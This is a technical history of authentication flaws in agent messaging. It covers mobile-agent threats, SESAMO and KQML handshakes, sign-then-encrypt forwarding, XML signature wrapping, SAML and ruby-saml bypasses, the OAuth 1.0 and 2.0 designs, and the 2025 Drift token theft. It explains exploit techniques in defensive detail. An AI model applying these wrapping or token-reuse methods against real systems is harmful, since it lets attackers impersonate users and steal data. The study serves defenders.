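Building security into the language seems justified when a facilitator handles the message, because P's digest travels on to B, whereas an encrypted connection ends at the facilitator. The savings from authenticating only the last message, or from lazy authentication, are more doubtful. If P's authenticated last message only accepts "your offer", M can alter the offer beforehand, so the last message has to repeat all the terms. Lazy authentication works only if the source is still reachable and has a record of what it sent. For a payment, B would have to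 check before the money is sent.

### Mobile agents and dishonest hosts

Many researchers in the 1990s expected software agents to move between computers. A *mobile agent* stops running on one computer, moves to another with its code and data, and continues there. *Mobile Agent Security* (Jansen and Karygiannis, 1999), a survey of the threats written for NIST, calls the environment in which an agent runs a *platform*. Masquerade appears in all four of the survey's groups of threats: agents attacking platforms, agents attacking each other, platforms attacking agents, and attacks from outside.

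An agent may pose as another to gain access or to shift blame onto someone else. For example, it might pose as a well-known shop to collect credit card numbers. Jansen and Karygiannis point out that this harms the impersonated agent as well as the deceived one, especially where agents rely on reputation. A platform that poses as another can do more harm than an agent, because it controls the visiting agent's code and data and can watch every instruction. If P carries its private key to such a platform, M can use the key to sign new messages as P and does not need to hijack one.

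An interceptor can also copy and replay an entire agent, not just a single message such as a "buy order". The copied agent carries the same nonce as the original, so the recipient again needs a replay store to detect it.

A user can sign an agent before sending it out, but the signature protects only the original code and data, not anything the agent collects on the way. Jansen and Karygiannis describe one remedy, a *path history*. Each platform signs an entry with its own identity and that of the next platform, and includes the previous entry in the digest. If an attacker diverts the agent to a different platform, that platform can see that the last entry names another destination. Checking the history takes longer with every stop, and a platform on the route can still misbehave, although its signature makes the visit hard to deny.

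Platforms can also sign the results an agent collects. Jansen and Karygiannis warn that the signature must cover enough context, such as the time and the query. Otherwise, an agent could get the platform to sign any content.

In *Multi-agent system security for mobile communication*, Borselius (2003) proposed using ordinary signatures and certificates to limit the damage a dishonest host can do when an agent must carry a signing key. He also proposed spreading the risk over several agents. He complained that the agent community had paid little attention to security and that papers often cited solutions that didn't address all the issues. NIST withdrew Jansen and Karygiannis's report in 2018 because systems had become significantly more complex.

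### Wong and Sycara: making an agent's owner answerable

A certificate may prove that a key belongs to agent P without showing whether P acts for a particular firm. Wong and Sycara (1999), in *Adding Security and Trust to Multi-Agent Systems*, treated proving whom an agent represents as a separate problem. They proposed that agents prove they know secrets otherwise known only to the people or organisations they represent. An agent would have to do this without revealing the secret, because the recipient could reuse it. They also made whoever deploys an agent liable for its actions.

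One security design from this period was for RETSINA, a system in which agents find each other through name servers and matchmakers. A name server gives an agent's network address, and a matchmaker lists what agents can do. The Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Secure Agent Name Server* project warned that a malicious agent might remove its competitors from these directories. A malicious agent M would not need to forge a payment request if it could remove the usual supplier of another agent, P, from them.

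*Developing Secure Agent Systems Using Delegation Based Trust Management*, by Kagal, Finin and Joshi, describes Wong and Sycara's design. An authority certifies each agent's key at its deployer's request, and certificates link the agent to its deployer and its actions. Certified identities make it harder to register under another agent's name. Separate protocols govern registration, removal and lookup. Wong and Sycara planned to add SSL, the forerunner of TLS, for messages between agents.

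*Securing Multi Agent Societies*, by Singh and Sycara, builds on Wong and Sycara's work. To authenticate P, another agent sends it a random string s, and P applies its private key to s and returns the result. To sign a document d, P applies the same key to the document's digest, H(d). This report's own analysis found that these two rules together let an attacker, M, obtain P's signature on a document P has not seen. M writes an order to pay M 1,200 euros, computes its digest and sends the digest to P as the "random" string. P's reply, meant to prove its identity, is a valid signature on the order. P can prevent this by using a separate key for authentication, or by signing a text that states its purpose and names both parties.

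The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body, published specifications for agent systems in which a management service kept the identities of all registered agents. Kagal and colleagues report that FIPA did not require authentication, so one agent could pose as another. FIPA had begun work on security in 1998 but later declared the unfinished security specifications obsolete.

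### SESAMO: signatures with and without names

Sierra, Hernández and colleagues, in *Secure Communications in Multi-Agent Systems Protecting KQML*, returned to the 1995 handshake in 2004. Their SESAMO is a helper program that encrypts, signs and checks messages so that the agent itself needs few changes. Unlike their predecessors, they wrote down what each signature covers. After the two sides have exchanged lists of the algorithms they support, the protocol runs as follows:

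1. P → B: Np, Sign(P; Np, P, B)
2. B → P: Nb, Enc(pkP; S), Sign(B; Np, Nb, K)
3. P → B: Np, Nb, Enc(K; m), Sign(P; m)

Np and Nb are nonces, S is a secret value that B chooses, and the session key K is a digest of all three. Message 1 names both parties, so M cannot redirect it to another agent. Message 2 names neither party, and original analysis of the printed formats suggests that M can exploit this.

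M intercepts P's first message and contacts B under its own name, using the same nonce Np. B answers with an S that M can read and a signature over Np, Nb and K. M encrypts S with P's public key and forwards it with B's signature. P verifies the signature and concludes that it shares K only with B. M can now read P's payment requests, but it still can't pose as P to B, because B uses P's public key to encrypt the secret for any session in P's name. Denning and Sacco's 1981 protocol had a similar flaw because it signed a key without naming the agent it was for.

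Message 3 can be replayed because SESAMO dropped the one-time message IDs of 1995 and keeps the same two nonces throughout the session. Until the agents change K, M can resend P's payment request and B will find the encryption and the signature valid. The supplier is then paid twice unless the request itself contains an order number that B has stored.

M can also alter the lists of algorithms, since no signature covers them. For example, it could delete the better ciphers and leave only weak ones. SESAMO can also let ordinary KQML messages through when the other side has no SESAMO module, which Sierra and colleagues presented as an advantage because agents can always communicate. M can therefore avoid authentication by pretending to have no module, unless P's owner configures SESAMO to block unauthenticated messages.

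Sierra and colleagues had not yet fully described an implementation. They suggested that future work could replace SESAMO with IPsec, which protects data packets sent between computers. IPsec would make P's requests harder to copy or alter on the network, but if several agents ran on P's computer, B could not identify which one had sent a request from IPsec alone.

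## 2001 to 2025: valid signatures moved into forged messages

SESAMO specified exactly what each signature covered. The standards that most people used for signed email and web services in the same years were less exact. Even with the cryptography working correctly, B could successfully verify P's signature and then carry out a request that P had never made, or had made to somebody else.

### Signed for one reader, encrypted for another

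A programmer who wants a message to be both private and authenticated will probably have P sign it and then encrypt the result. Davis (2001), in *Defective Sign & Encrypt in S/MIME, PKCS#7, MOSS, PEM, PGP, and XML*, showed that this gives the recipient less assurance than it seems to. Suppose P sends M a signed IOU:

P → M: Enc(pkM; Sign(P; "I owe you 10,000 dollars"))

M decrypts it, leaves the signature alone, and encrypts the signed text for B:

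M → B: Enc(pkB; Sign(P; "I owe you 10,000 dollars"))

B opens a message that only B can read and finds a promise to pay "you", validly signed by P. B will naturally conclude that P owes B the money. But the signature only shows who wrote the text. Anyone with B's public key could have encrypted it, including the person P originally sent it to. Davis called this *surreptitious forwarding*. In another of his examples, the signed text is "The deal is off", and the recipient takes revenge for the cancelled deal by forwarding it to the sender's next business partner.

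Denning and Sacco's 1981 key exchange had the same flaw. Davis found it in every secure email standard, old and new, and attributed its survival partly to a misleading sentence in a 1990 paper by I'Anson and Mitchell. That paper repaired the X.509 protocol, in which an attacker could replace the sender's signature on an encrypted message. In the repaired version, the sender signed before encrypting and included the recipient's name in the signed part, but the paper explained only the change of order. Later mail standards adopted the new order but omitted the recipient's name.

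Members of the groups behind PEM (an early email standard), S/MIME and the XML security standards told Davis that they had discussed surreptitious forwarding and chose not to address it. The PEM group thought that context would usually expose the trick, since a letter that begins "Dear Bob" is not meant for Charlie. That may be true of letters between people, but a payment agent's requests have no salutation. The group also regarded forwarding as a type of replay, which no email mechanism can prevent. That was too pessimistic, because including the recipient's name in the signed text does stop M from redirecting a message.

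The simplest repair follows Abadi and Needham's advice to name the parties:

P → B: Enc(pkB; Sign(P; "to B", m))

Davis also described repairs that don't require a name in the text. For example, P can sign a second time outside the encryption and include a digest of B's public key. This fits the existing S/MIME format but takes more computation. Whichever repair P uses, B has to require it and warn its user about messages that lack it.

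Not everyone blamed the standards. One reader, derek, replied in *crypto flaw in secure mail standards* that the cryptography was fine, that the problem was how email programs used it, and that signing the "To" and "Cc" fields would fix the problem. Davis answered such arguments by pointing to SSL, which programmers could use safely without first learning to design a protocol, and he wanted the same for stored messages.

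### XML signature wrapping

Many web services of the 2000s exchanged requests in XML, a format that stores data in nested, named elements. The XML Signature standard lets P sign one element instead of a whole message. P gives the element an identifier, computes its digest, and signs a short record of both. The signature stays valid if somebody copies the element into another document, which helps when several programs process a document in turn.

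McIntosh and Austel (2005), in *XML Signature Element Wrapping Attacks and Countermeasures*, showed how M can exploit this. Their example was a request for a share price. With P's payment request in its place, and most of the detail removed, the original message looks like this:

```
<Envelope>
  <Header>
    <Signature> signs the element "r1" </Signature>
  </Header>
  <Body Id="r1"> pay 120 euros to account 4471 </Body>
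</Envelope>
```

M moves the signed element and puts a new one where it used to be:

```
<Envelope>
  <Header>
    <Signature> signs the element "r1" </Signature>
    <Wrapper>
      <Body Id="r1"> pay 120 euros to account 4471 </Body>
    </Wrapper>
  </Header>
  <Body Id="r2"> pay 1,200 euros to account 9999 </Body>
</Envelope>
```

B's signature check finds r1 inside the wrapper and succeeds because M hasn't changed it. B's payment program reads the body directly under the envelope, which is M's. It ignores the wrapper because recipients of SOAP messages, the type used here, by default ignore header elements they don't recognise. Gajek, Liao and Schwenk later described the underlying fault: the verifier returns only true or false for the whole document, even when P signed just part of it. The result doesn't show the payment program which part was signed.

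McIntosh and Austel first proposed that B require the signed element to be the body directly under the envelope, not just any element with that name. This rule doesn't protect optional elements. Suppose P also signs an optional "ReplyTo" element, which gives the address for B's answer. M hides that element in a wrapper. B finds no ReplyTo in the usual place, assumes that P didn't include one, and returns the answer over the connection on which the request arrived, which may be M's. To prevent this, P has to sign a reference to the element's full path, so that the check fails if the element is no longer at that path.

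### SAML and the 2012 study

The Security Assertion Markup Language (SAML) is a format that one site uses to confirm a user's identity to another. When a user visits a service, it redirects the browser to an *identity provider*, where the user logs in. The identity provider signs an *assertion*, a statement such as "this is Anna" with an expiry time, and the browser carries it back to the service. The service verifies the signature and lets Anna in. Programs can include the same assertions in requests to web services, so P can be the user and B the service.

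OASIS's *Defective sign & encrypt vis-a-vis SAML* shows that SAML's designers were already asking in July 2001 whether Davis's flaw affected them. A SAML assertion can name its audience, which is in effect Davis's repair. Wrapping gets around that repair because B reads the audience from the part that M wrote. SAML also requires signatures to refer to elements by identifier, which rules out McIntosh and Austel's remedy of signing the path.

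M can get a genuine signed assertion without intercepting anything, by opening an account with the same identity provider and logging in. The assertion identifies M and passes through M's own browser, so TLS doesn't stop M from altering the message. M then adds an unsigned assertion that identifies P and moves the signed one to where only the signature check will find it.

In 2012, Somorovsky, Mayer and colleagues tried such attacks on 14 SAML products and libraries in *On Breaking SAML*, and found 11 vulnerable. Even an expired assertion was enough, because M can write a new expiry time into the forged one. Three of the 14 also accepted assertions whose signature was missing or, in one case, never checked. The mistake that let an attack succeed could be very simple. ipsec.pl quotes code from a 2012 bug report for JIRA, a project-tracking program. The code lists all the assertions in a document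 and uses the first, so M only has to put the forged assertion at the top.

M could get around the defences in several products. Three required a signature over the entire response, but M could build a new response and put the old one inside it. OpenSAML, a widely used library, compared the identifier of the signed assertion with that of the assertion it was about to use, and rejected documents that contained the same identifier twice. However, a bug in the underlying XML software made it miss duplicates in certain places. If two assertions had the same identifier, the C++ version verified the first and the Java version verified the last, so M had to order them to suit the version.

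Salesforce responded to the study by accepting only messages with a single assertion. Somorovsky and colleagues tested this restriction by hand and found no way to bypass it. A few months later, their automated tool bypassed it by hiding the genuine assertion inside the audience field.

Only Microsoft's SharePoint 2010 and the open-source SimpleSAMLphp withstood every test. The researchers couldn't inspect Microsoft's code. SimpleSAMLphp extracts each assertion from the document, checks that the signature refers to that assertion, verifies the signature, and reads the user's identity from the same extracted assertion.

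### ruby-saml: two parsers and one document

To sign an assertion, an identity provider puts the assertion's digest into a short element called SignedInfo and signs that element rather than the assertion itself. B must therefore check both that the signature matches SignedInfo and that the digest in SignedInfo matches the assertion.

ruby-saml, a library that adds SAML logins to programs written in Ruby, made both checks but used two different parsers to collect the pieces. A parser is software that turns the text of a document into elements a program can use. GitHub's *Sign in as anyone* explains how researchers discovered the problem while the company was considering the library for its own logins. The two parsers, REXML and Nokogiri, could find different signatures in the same document, so M includes two:

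| What ruby-saml reads | Parser | What M supplies |
|---|---|---|
| SignedInfo | Nokogiri | A genuine one, from something the identity provider signed |
| Signature value | REXML | The genuine value that belongs to it |
| Assertion | Nokogiri | A forged one: "this is P" |
| Digest | REXML | M's own digest of the forged assertion |

The signature matches SignedInfo and the digest matches the assertion, so both checks succeed. But the digest doesn't come from the SignedInfo that the identity provider signed, and ruby-saml never checked that it did. According to GitHub, the library would have been secure against this attack, even with two parsers, if it had taken the digest from the SignedInfo it had already extracted.

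M still needs something that the identity provider has signed. PortSwigger's *The Fragile Lock* points out that an outsider will find it very difficult to obtain an assertion but can use other signed documents instead. Some identity providers publish signed descriptions of their service, and others may return a signed error message in response to a deliberately invalid login request. In PortSwigger's *SAML roulette*, researchers used the ruby-saml flaws to gain administrator access to GitLab Enterprise, a software development platform, without logging in first.

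A participant in GitHub's bug bounty programme demonstrated the first bypass on 4 November 2024. Eight days later, a GitHub researcher found a second one that defeated the planned fix for the first. Repaired versions followed in March 2025. *CVE-2025-25291* (2025), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), gives their numbers as 1.12.4 and 1.18.0. The initial fix kept both parsers to avoid breaking programs that relied on the library.

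Version 1.12.4 was only a partial repair. It rejected malformed documents and a type of declaration that the earlier exploit had used, but PortSwigger reported in December 2025 that M could still make the parsers disagree by manipulating namespaces, which XML uses to distinguish same-named elements from different vocabularies. Averlon's *CVE-2025-66567* attributes this to an incomplete fix and gives 1.18.0 as the safe version, so a firm that had installed 1.12.4 in March had to upgrade again.

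### Canonical encoding

XML allows the same data to be written in many ways. For example, an element's attributes can appear in any order. If a program rewrites a document in an equivalent form, the digest changes and a legitimate message fails the check. The signer and verifier therefore convert the data to a *canonical encoding*, a single agreed way of writing it, and compute the digest over that. For XML, the rules cover details including attribute order, spaces and character encoding. Some recent agent protocols do the same with JSON.

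The application, however, usually reads the original document. If the conversion removes something, M can add it to the original without affecting the signature. Suppose M has an account under the name `p@firm.example.attacker.example` and, once the identity provider has signed the assertion, inserts a comment:

```
p@firm.example<!-- -->.attacker.example
```

The canonical encoding can leave out comments, so the signature remains valid. An application that reads only the text before the comment mistakes M for `p@firm.example`. *CVE-2026-57580* describes such a flaw in the login server authentik, where M could attach an outside identity to P's existing account. The flaw affected only servers set to match users by username or email address, which is not the default. Versions 2026.2.6 and 2026.5.5 fix it.

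The conversion can also fail. PortSwigger found that one unusual namespace declaration causes an error in libxml2, which many SAML libraries use to process XML. Nokogiri handled the error by returning an empty string, and ruby-saml 1.12.4 computed the digest of that string. The digest of an empty string is always the same, so M could put it in the digest field and write anything in the assertion.

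SimpleSAMLphp, one of the two systems that nobody could break in 2012, had the same weakness through a library it depends on. SimpleSAMLphp (2025), in *Signature bypass vulnerability*, tells users to update that library to version 3.1.4. SimpleSAMLphp made sure to read the same element it had verified, but this didn't help when the digest was computed over bytes that contained none of that element. A third library, Node-SAML, had both kinds of fault. Trojanowska-Korepta (2026), in *CVE-2025-54419*, attributes its flaw to a canonical encoding that departed from the standard and to parsers that read the same input differently. Node-SAML fixed the flaw in version 5.1.0.

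### Acting only on the verified bytes

Plain signature wrapping also still occurs, two decades after McIntosh and Austel described it. Okta's advisory on CVE-2025-46572 (2025) describes a flaw that let anyone with a document signed by the identity provider impersonate any user. authentik's *CVE-2026-47201* describes another, from 2026. In August 2026, Cyber Security News' *Claude AI Finds SAML Security Flaws* reported that a researcher at Oblique Security had used Anthropic's Claude Opus to look for such errors. The model found complete login bypasses in four projects, three of them by wrapping, and attackers can presumably run the same search.

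Criminals exploit faults in SAML verification. Fortinet, a maker of firewalls, disclosed in December 2025 that a crafted SAML response could let an attacker bypass the login on several of its products. According to Wiz's *CVE-2025-59718*, the US cybersecurity agency added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities within a week. The products verified signatures incorrectly, but the flaw did not necessarily involve wrapping.

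Somorovsky and colleagues proposed to prevent wrapping with a rule that the application should process only what the verifier has hashed. The verifier passes on the verified part and discards the rest, instead of returning true or false. M's forged assertion never reaches the application unless M can forge a signature. GitHub gave much the same advice in 2025. Applied strictly, the rule means that the application reads the exact bytes that were hashed. It would then read M's full name without the comment, and after a failed conversion it would have nothing to read and would have to refuse the login.

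The rule is hard to follow when an application also needs the surrounding message, or when a firm uses a separate gateway to check signatures before the application receives anything. For these cases, Somorovsky and colleagues suggested that the verifier choose a random value, attach it to every element it has verified, and send the value along with the document. The application then ignores any element without it. If the value is 128 bits long, M has one chance in 2^128 of guessing it. SAML's rules for the structure of an assertion don't allow the extra attribute, so either the standard would have to change or developers would have to put the value somewhere less obvious.

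Older formats such as PKCS#7 and OpenPGP compute one digest over the whole document and append the signature. M has no signed element to move, but programs along the way also can't reformat the document or add to it without invalidating the signature. Davis found surreptitious forwarding in these formats, so a payment agent that acts on exactly the bytes P signed must still check that they include its own name.

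## 2007 to 2025: bearer tokens and what happens when they are stolen

A signature is useful only if the signer and verifier agree on exactly which text it covers. Many web programmers struggled with this in the first version of OAuth, in which P normally signed its requests. The second version, from 2012, lets P send a bearer token instead.

Without OAuth, the firm would have to give P its password for the payment service B. P could then do anything the firm can do, and the firm could lock P out only by changing the password. With OAuth, as described in *The OAuth 1.0 Protocol* (Hammer-Lahav, 2010), the firm logs in at B itself and approves P's request for access. B then gives P a token, which can have limited permissions and a limited lifetime. The firm can cancel the token without changing its password. A small group of web developers finalized the first version of OAuth in October 2007.

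### One payment request in both versions

In OAuth 1.0, P shares two secrets with B. The client secret identifies P, and the token secret comes with the firm's approval. P joins them into a single key and computes a MAC over the request:

MAC(client secret & token secret; method, address, parameters)

The parameters include the time, a nonce and, if P sends the order as a web form, the order itself. Neither secret travels with the request. In OAuth 2.0, an *authorisation server* gives P a token once the firm has approved, and P attaches that token to each request it sends to B. Leaving out a few technical fields, the two requests look like this:

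| Part of the request | OAuth 1.0 | OAuth 2.0 with a bearer token |
|---|---|---|
| Method and address | `POST https://b.example/pay` | `POST https://b.example/pay` |
| Agent | `oauth_consumer_key="agent-p"` | none |
| Firm's permission | `oauth_token="firm-17"` | `Authorization: Bearer mF_9.B5f-4.1JqM` |
| Time | `oauth_timestamp="1283335200"` | none |
| Nonce | `oauth_nonce="83127"` | none |
| Proof | `oauth_signature="..."` | none |
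| Order | `amount=120&account=4471` | `amount=120&account=4471` |

If M copies the OAuth 1.0 request and changes the account number, B computes a different MAC and rejects the request. If M resends the request unchanged, B rejects it if it has kept a record of the nonce. M needs only the token from the OAuth 2.0 request, and can attach it to an order to pay 1,200 euros to account 9999.

OAuth 1.0 protected less than this comparison suggests. The signature covers the order only because P sent it as a web form. If P sends it as JSON, as agents usually do today, the signature covers the address and the nonce but not the amount or the account. M can then intercept the request, replace the account number with its own and forward it, and B will find the signature valid. Hammer-Lahav warned that servers need TLS or some other protection for the parts the signature doesn't cover. B's replies carry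 no signature.

OAuth 1.0 also had a method called PLAINTEXT, which requires an encrypted connection. P sends the two secrets instead of a signature and can omit the time and the nonce. Programs that used this method relied on encryption and secrecy five years before OAuth 2.0 made that the norm.

### Why OAuth 2.0 dropped the signature

To check an OAuth 1.0 signature, B has to rebuild the signed text exactly from the request it received. P and B each collect the parameters from the address, the header and the form, decode them, encode them again by OAuth's own rules, sort them and join them. A space must become `%20`, although web forms commonly use a plus sign, and any letters in such codes must be capitals. If P's software gets one character wrong, the MAC doesn't match, and the mismatch doesn't show where the error is.

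In a message quoted by Laurie (2010), David Recordon of Facebook wrote that it was "the process of generating signatures that was too difficult" for developers. Others in the OAuth 2.0 working group had the same experience. Justin Richer of MITRE said that the old signing method had "caused countless problems" and that he had helped someone debug it between two of his emails to the group.

Richer's remark comes from a September 2010 exchange about whether a simpler signature was possible. Brian Eaton of Google had proposed that P send the exact string it signed, as JSON, so that B would not have to rebuild it. One participant objected that B might verify this string and then act on the rest of the request without comparing the two, which is the error behind XML signature wrapping. Hammer-Lahav thought the comparison was equally hard either way, and that sending the signed string would only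 make it easier for servers to skip it. Panzer (2010), in *Google's view on signatures in the core OAuth2 spec*, replied that he had already written such checks for another protocol. His approach was to treat the message as if it had arrived tied to a rock thrown through the window, so that its security did not depend on how it was delivered. Two years later, Somorovsky and colleagues proposed a similar rule for SAML, that a program should act only on what it has verified.

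Hammer-Lahav argued for keeping signatures because some programmers turn off certificate checking when a certificate causes an error. Anyone between P and B can then pose as B and collect the token. A mistyped address can also send the token to a stranger. *OAuth 2.0 Bearer tokens*, an undated reply to him, argues that a well-designed token expires soon and works at only one service. The authorisation server can also refuse to issue a token for an address it doesn't recognise, which guards against many typing errors.

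The same reply argues convincingly that the old signatures would not have protected careless programmers anyway. If they turn off certificate checking, an attacker can still read signed requests, forge the unsigned responses and change JSON orders. The reply adds that large services don't keep a record of every nonce in practice, because it is too hard to keep consistent across many machines. They check only the timestamp, so an attacker can resend a signed request while it is still recent. The reply gives no measurements for this, but the difficulty is real for any service that runs on more than a few servers.

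Bearer tokens can also limit what a thief gains by breaking into a server. To check a MAC, an OAuth 1.0 server needs a readable copy of everyone's secrets, and Hammer-Lahav acknowledged that a thief who obtained this database could act for any user. A server that receives bearer tokens signed by an issuer needs only the issuer's public key, which a thief can't use to forge tokens.

But the reply omits the main difference between the two versions. An attacker who intercepts a signed request can repeat it or change its unsigned parts, but doesn't learn the token secret, so the attack ends when the attacker loses access to the connection. With an intercepted bearer token, the attacker can disconnect and still write new requests until the token expires or someone revokes it.

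The working group sided with the critics of signatures. In July 2012, Hammer-Lahav, by then writing as Eran Hammer, announced that he had resigned as lead author after three years and more than two dozen drafts. Financial Cryptography reprints the opening of his announcement, in which he called OAuth 2.0 "a bad protocol". Carvalho (2012), in *OAuth 2.0 and the road to hell*, passed on complaints about the protocol, including that it "relies solely on TLS". Tschofenig (2012), in *Oauth blog post*, wrote more calmly that the group had disagreed with its editor about some design decisions, particularly one about security, as happens in other groups too.

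Jones and Hardt published the rules for bearer tokens that October. The rules made TLS compulsory and required P to check B's certificate before sending a token. Hammer-Lahav expected programmers to turn this check off.

### Recipients that reuse a token

Even with that check, TLS doesn't prevent token redirect, in which a server that receives P's token, such as M's catalogue service, presents it to B. OAuth 1.0 prevented this almost by accident. P's signature covers the address of the server it is calling, so M cannot reuse the signature at B, and M never receives the secret needed to make a new one. A bearer token lacks this protection unless the issuer adds it.

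In the 2010 debate, prateek pointed out in *What's the use case for signing OAuth 2.0 requests?* that SAML already required the signed message to include the recipient's address, while the OAuth 2.0 drafts seemed to leave the token's contents undefined. In 2012, Jones and Hardt still left the token's format open but recommended including the intended audience in the token.

To name the right audience, the authorisation server has to know where P intends to use the token. Some systems put the address in a field meant for permissions. RFC 8707, an OAuth extension from 2020, gave it a field of its own, called `resource`. If P wants to search M's catalogue, the exchange goes like this:

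1. P → authorisation server: a token, please, for resource = `https://catalogue.example`
2. Authorisation server → P: token with audience `https://catalogue.example`
3. P → M: search request and token
4. M → B: "pay 1,200 euros to account 9999" and the same token
5. B → M: refused, because the audience is not B

P needs a separate token for B, and M never sees that one. The protection weakens if the issuer lists several servers in one token, which Jones and Hardt allow, because every server on the list can then use the token at the others. P must also check that the address in its token request is the one it is about to call. If M can persuade P to request a token for B and send it to M, M can use it at B, which will accept it because the token names B as its audience. An honest server can cause a similar problem by forwarding its caller's token to another service, so MCP, a protocol for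 connecting AI agents to tools, forbids such forwarding.

### Short lifetimes and refresh tokens

Audience restriction does not stop a thief who steals a token for B from using it at B. For that case, Jones and Hardt recommend tokens that last an hour or less. In their example, an authorisation server returns a *refresh token* and an access token that expires after 3,600 seconds. P sends the access token to B. It sends the refresh token only to the authorisation server, which returns a new access token, so nobody at the firm has to log in every hour.

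If M finds an access token in a log, M can use it for an hour at most. This limits a thief who collects old logs, but M needs only seconds to make a payment, and a program can copy a great deal of data in an hour. If M also gets the refresh token, the short lifetime hardly matters, because M can renew its access as P does. If P has a client secret, the authorisation server normally requires that too, so M has to steal it as well, but programs often keep it close to the tokens.

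Many authorisation servers therefore use *refresh-token rotation*, in which each refresh token works only once and is replaced when used. Suppose M steals refresh token R1 and uses it at 10:00, receiving R2. When P presents R1 at 10:30, the server detects that it has already been used. Two parties must have had R1, and the server cannot determine which one stole it, so it cancels R2 too and the firm has to approve P again.

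M has still had half an hour, and it may keep a working access token for longer if B accepts tokens until they expire without checking with the authorisation server. If P is idle over a weekend, nothing exposes M until Monday. If M can read the place where P stores its tokens, M never has to refresh, because it can copy each new access token that P obtains.

### The Drift thefts of August 2025

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Its owner, Salesloft, let customers connect it to other services, especially Salesforce, where companies keep records of their customers and sales. Salesloft held the OAuth tokens for these connections, so thieves who broke into Salesloft could reach the accounts of hundreds of companies.

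Salesloft's *Trust Center* summarises what the security firm Mandiant found. The intrusion began on 22 March 2025 in Salesloft's GitHub account, where it kept its code. The thieves used personal access tokens, which are themselves bearer credentials, to explore the account and search for secrets, and they copied code and secret settings. They then entered Drift's Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud environment and took the customers' OAuth tokens. In September, CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the thieves entered either system, or why it stored the tokens there.

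Google's report on the case, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), dates the thefts from Salesforce to between 8 August and at least 18 August. The thieves began by counting each company's records, with queries such as `SELECT COUNT() FROM Account;`. They exported large amounts of data, including users' names, email addresses and phone numbers, and the contents of support cases. Then they searched the data for further credentials, such as AWS keys, passwords, and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Larsen and colleagues judged that finding credentials was the main purpose of the theft. The thieves also deleted the records of their query jobs, but the logs survived.

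The thieves attached Drift's tokens to their own queries, which is the easiest form of message hijacking. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) describes the tokens as having been "replayed", but the thieves did not resend Drift's requests. They did not need to exploit a flaw in Salesforce or trick the chat agent's language model.

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app store. The cancellation came two days after the last date Google gives for the exports, and it could not recover the exported data or disable any passwords in it. Krebs on Security (2025) points out that Salesloft, in its notice that day, asked customers to reconnect Drift without telling them that tokens had been stolen. Customers who read only that notice had little reason to change passwords. Google published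 its warning six days later.

The first estimate of the damage was also too small. Salesloft said the incident affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, Google reported that the thieves had also used Drift Email tokens on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google now advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as possibly stolen. Salesloft could replace the OAuth credentials it managed centrally, but customers who had connected other services with their own API keys had to revoke those keys themselves. Drift went offline on 5 September and returned on 16 September.

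Google's report gives no number of victims, but Google's researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that they knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected. By early September, 22 companies had confirmed that they were affected, according to a later report in The Hacker News. The true number probably lies in between, because some of the 700 may have lost nothing and the count of 22 leaves out any victims that kept quiet.

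### What would have stopped it

Audience restriction would not have helped, since the thieves used Salesforce tokens at Salesforce. One-hour access tokens would have helped only if the thieves could not renew them, and The Hacker News reported that they had also taken refresh tokens. Refresh token rotation might have led Drift and the thieves to present the same token, which could have exposed the theft well before 20 August. This is a guess, because nobody has published how the thieves kept their access for ten days.

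Checking where requests come from looks more promising. Salesloft told its partners that Drift's traffic should come only from a known set of internet addresses, and that they should treat any other successful use of a Drift token as suspect. Of the 20 addresses that Larsen and colleagues linked to the thieves, 18 belonged to Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. If customers had set Salesforce to accept Drift's tokens only from Drift's addresses, it would have refused traffic from all 20. The thieves could perhaps have sent their queries from Drift's own AWS environment, which they had already entered, but then they would have been working inside a system that Salesloft could monitor. Clari, which now runs a joint trust centre with Salesloft, publishes the addresses of its own service so that customers can set up this restriction.

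Narrower permissions would have reduced the loss but not prevented it. A chat agent that greets website visitors may need to create or look up a contact, but it's less clear that it needs to export thousands of support cases, where customers tend to paste their passwords. How much access Drift needed depends on the features its customers had chosen.

OAuth 1.0-style signed requests would probably have made little difference. Drift would have needed the client secret and the token secrets to sign requests, and the thieves had access to its cloud environment long enough to look for both. Tokens tied to a private key, as in the later standards DPoP and mutual TLS, would have been useless to anyone who copied only the tokens. They would have protected Salesloft only if it had kept the key where the thieves could neither copy it nor sign with it.

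## 2015 to 2026: tokens that work only with the sender's key

The tokens stolen from Drift worked for the thieves because nothing tied them to Drift. A *key-bound token*, which standards call sender-constrained, works only with proof that its sender holds a particular private key. P can give this proof once per encrypted connection or in every request, and the choice affects what M can do with a request it intercepts.

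Either way, P needs a key that no other agent has, because agents that share a key can impersonate one another. According to figures cited in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treat agents as independent identities.

### Token Binding and why browsers dropped it

Token Binding was an attempt to protect all kinds of web tokens, including the cookies that keep people logged in. *Intent to Implement* (2015) announced work on it for Google's Chrome browser. The browser generates a separate key pair for each site. It signs part of the TLS handshake, the opening exchange of an encrypted connection, and sends the signature with its web requests (*Intent to Implement*). The site ties each token to the browser's public key and then accepts the token only with a signature from the matching private key. M can copy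 the token but cannot make that signature. If M also copies an old signature, the check fails because M's own connection has a different handshake.

Chrome never turned Token Binding on by default. After more than two years, Harper (2018) announced in *Intent to Remove* that Chrome would delete the code because its security benefit was too small to justify keeping it. Chrome had attempted Token Binding on fewer than 0.01% of encrypted web requests, but this is weak evidence about demand because users had to find the feature and switch it on themselves. Chrome's developers also said that they did not try to defend against malicious software on a user's computer, and that they had better tools against malicious scripts in web pages. Browser extensions and debugging tools relied on being able to copy tokens.

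Brian Campbell, who co-wrote the two OAuth standards described below, asked Chrome to reconsider. Another objector pointed out that a compromised service could take a token it had received and use it at a different service. Better protection inside the browser does not prevent this attack, which is called token redirect.

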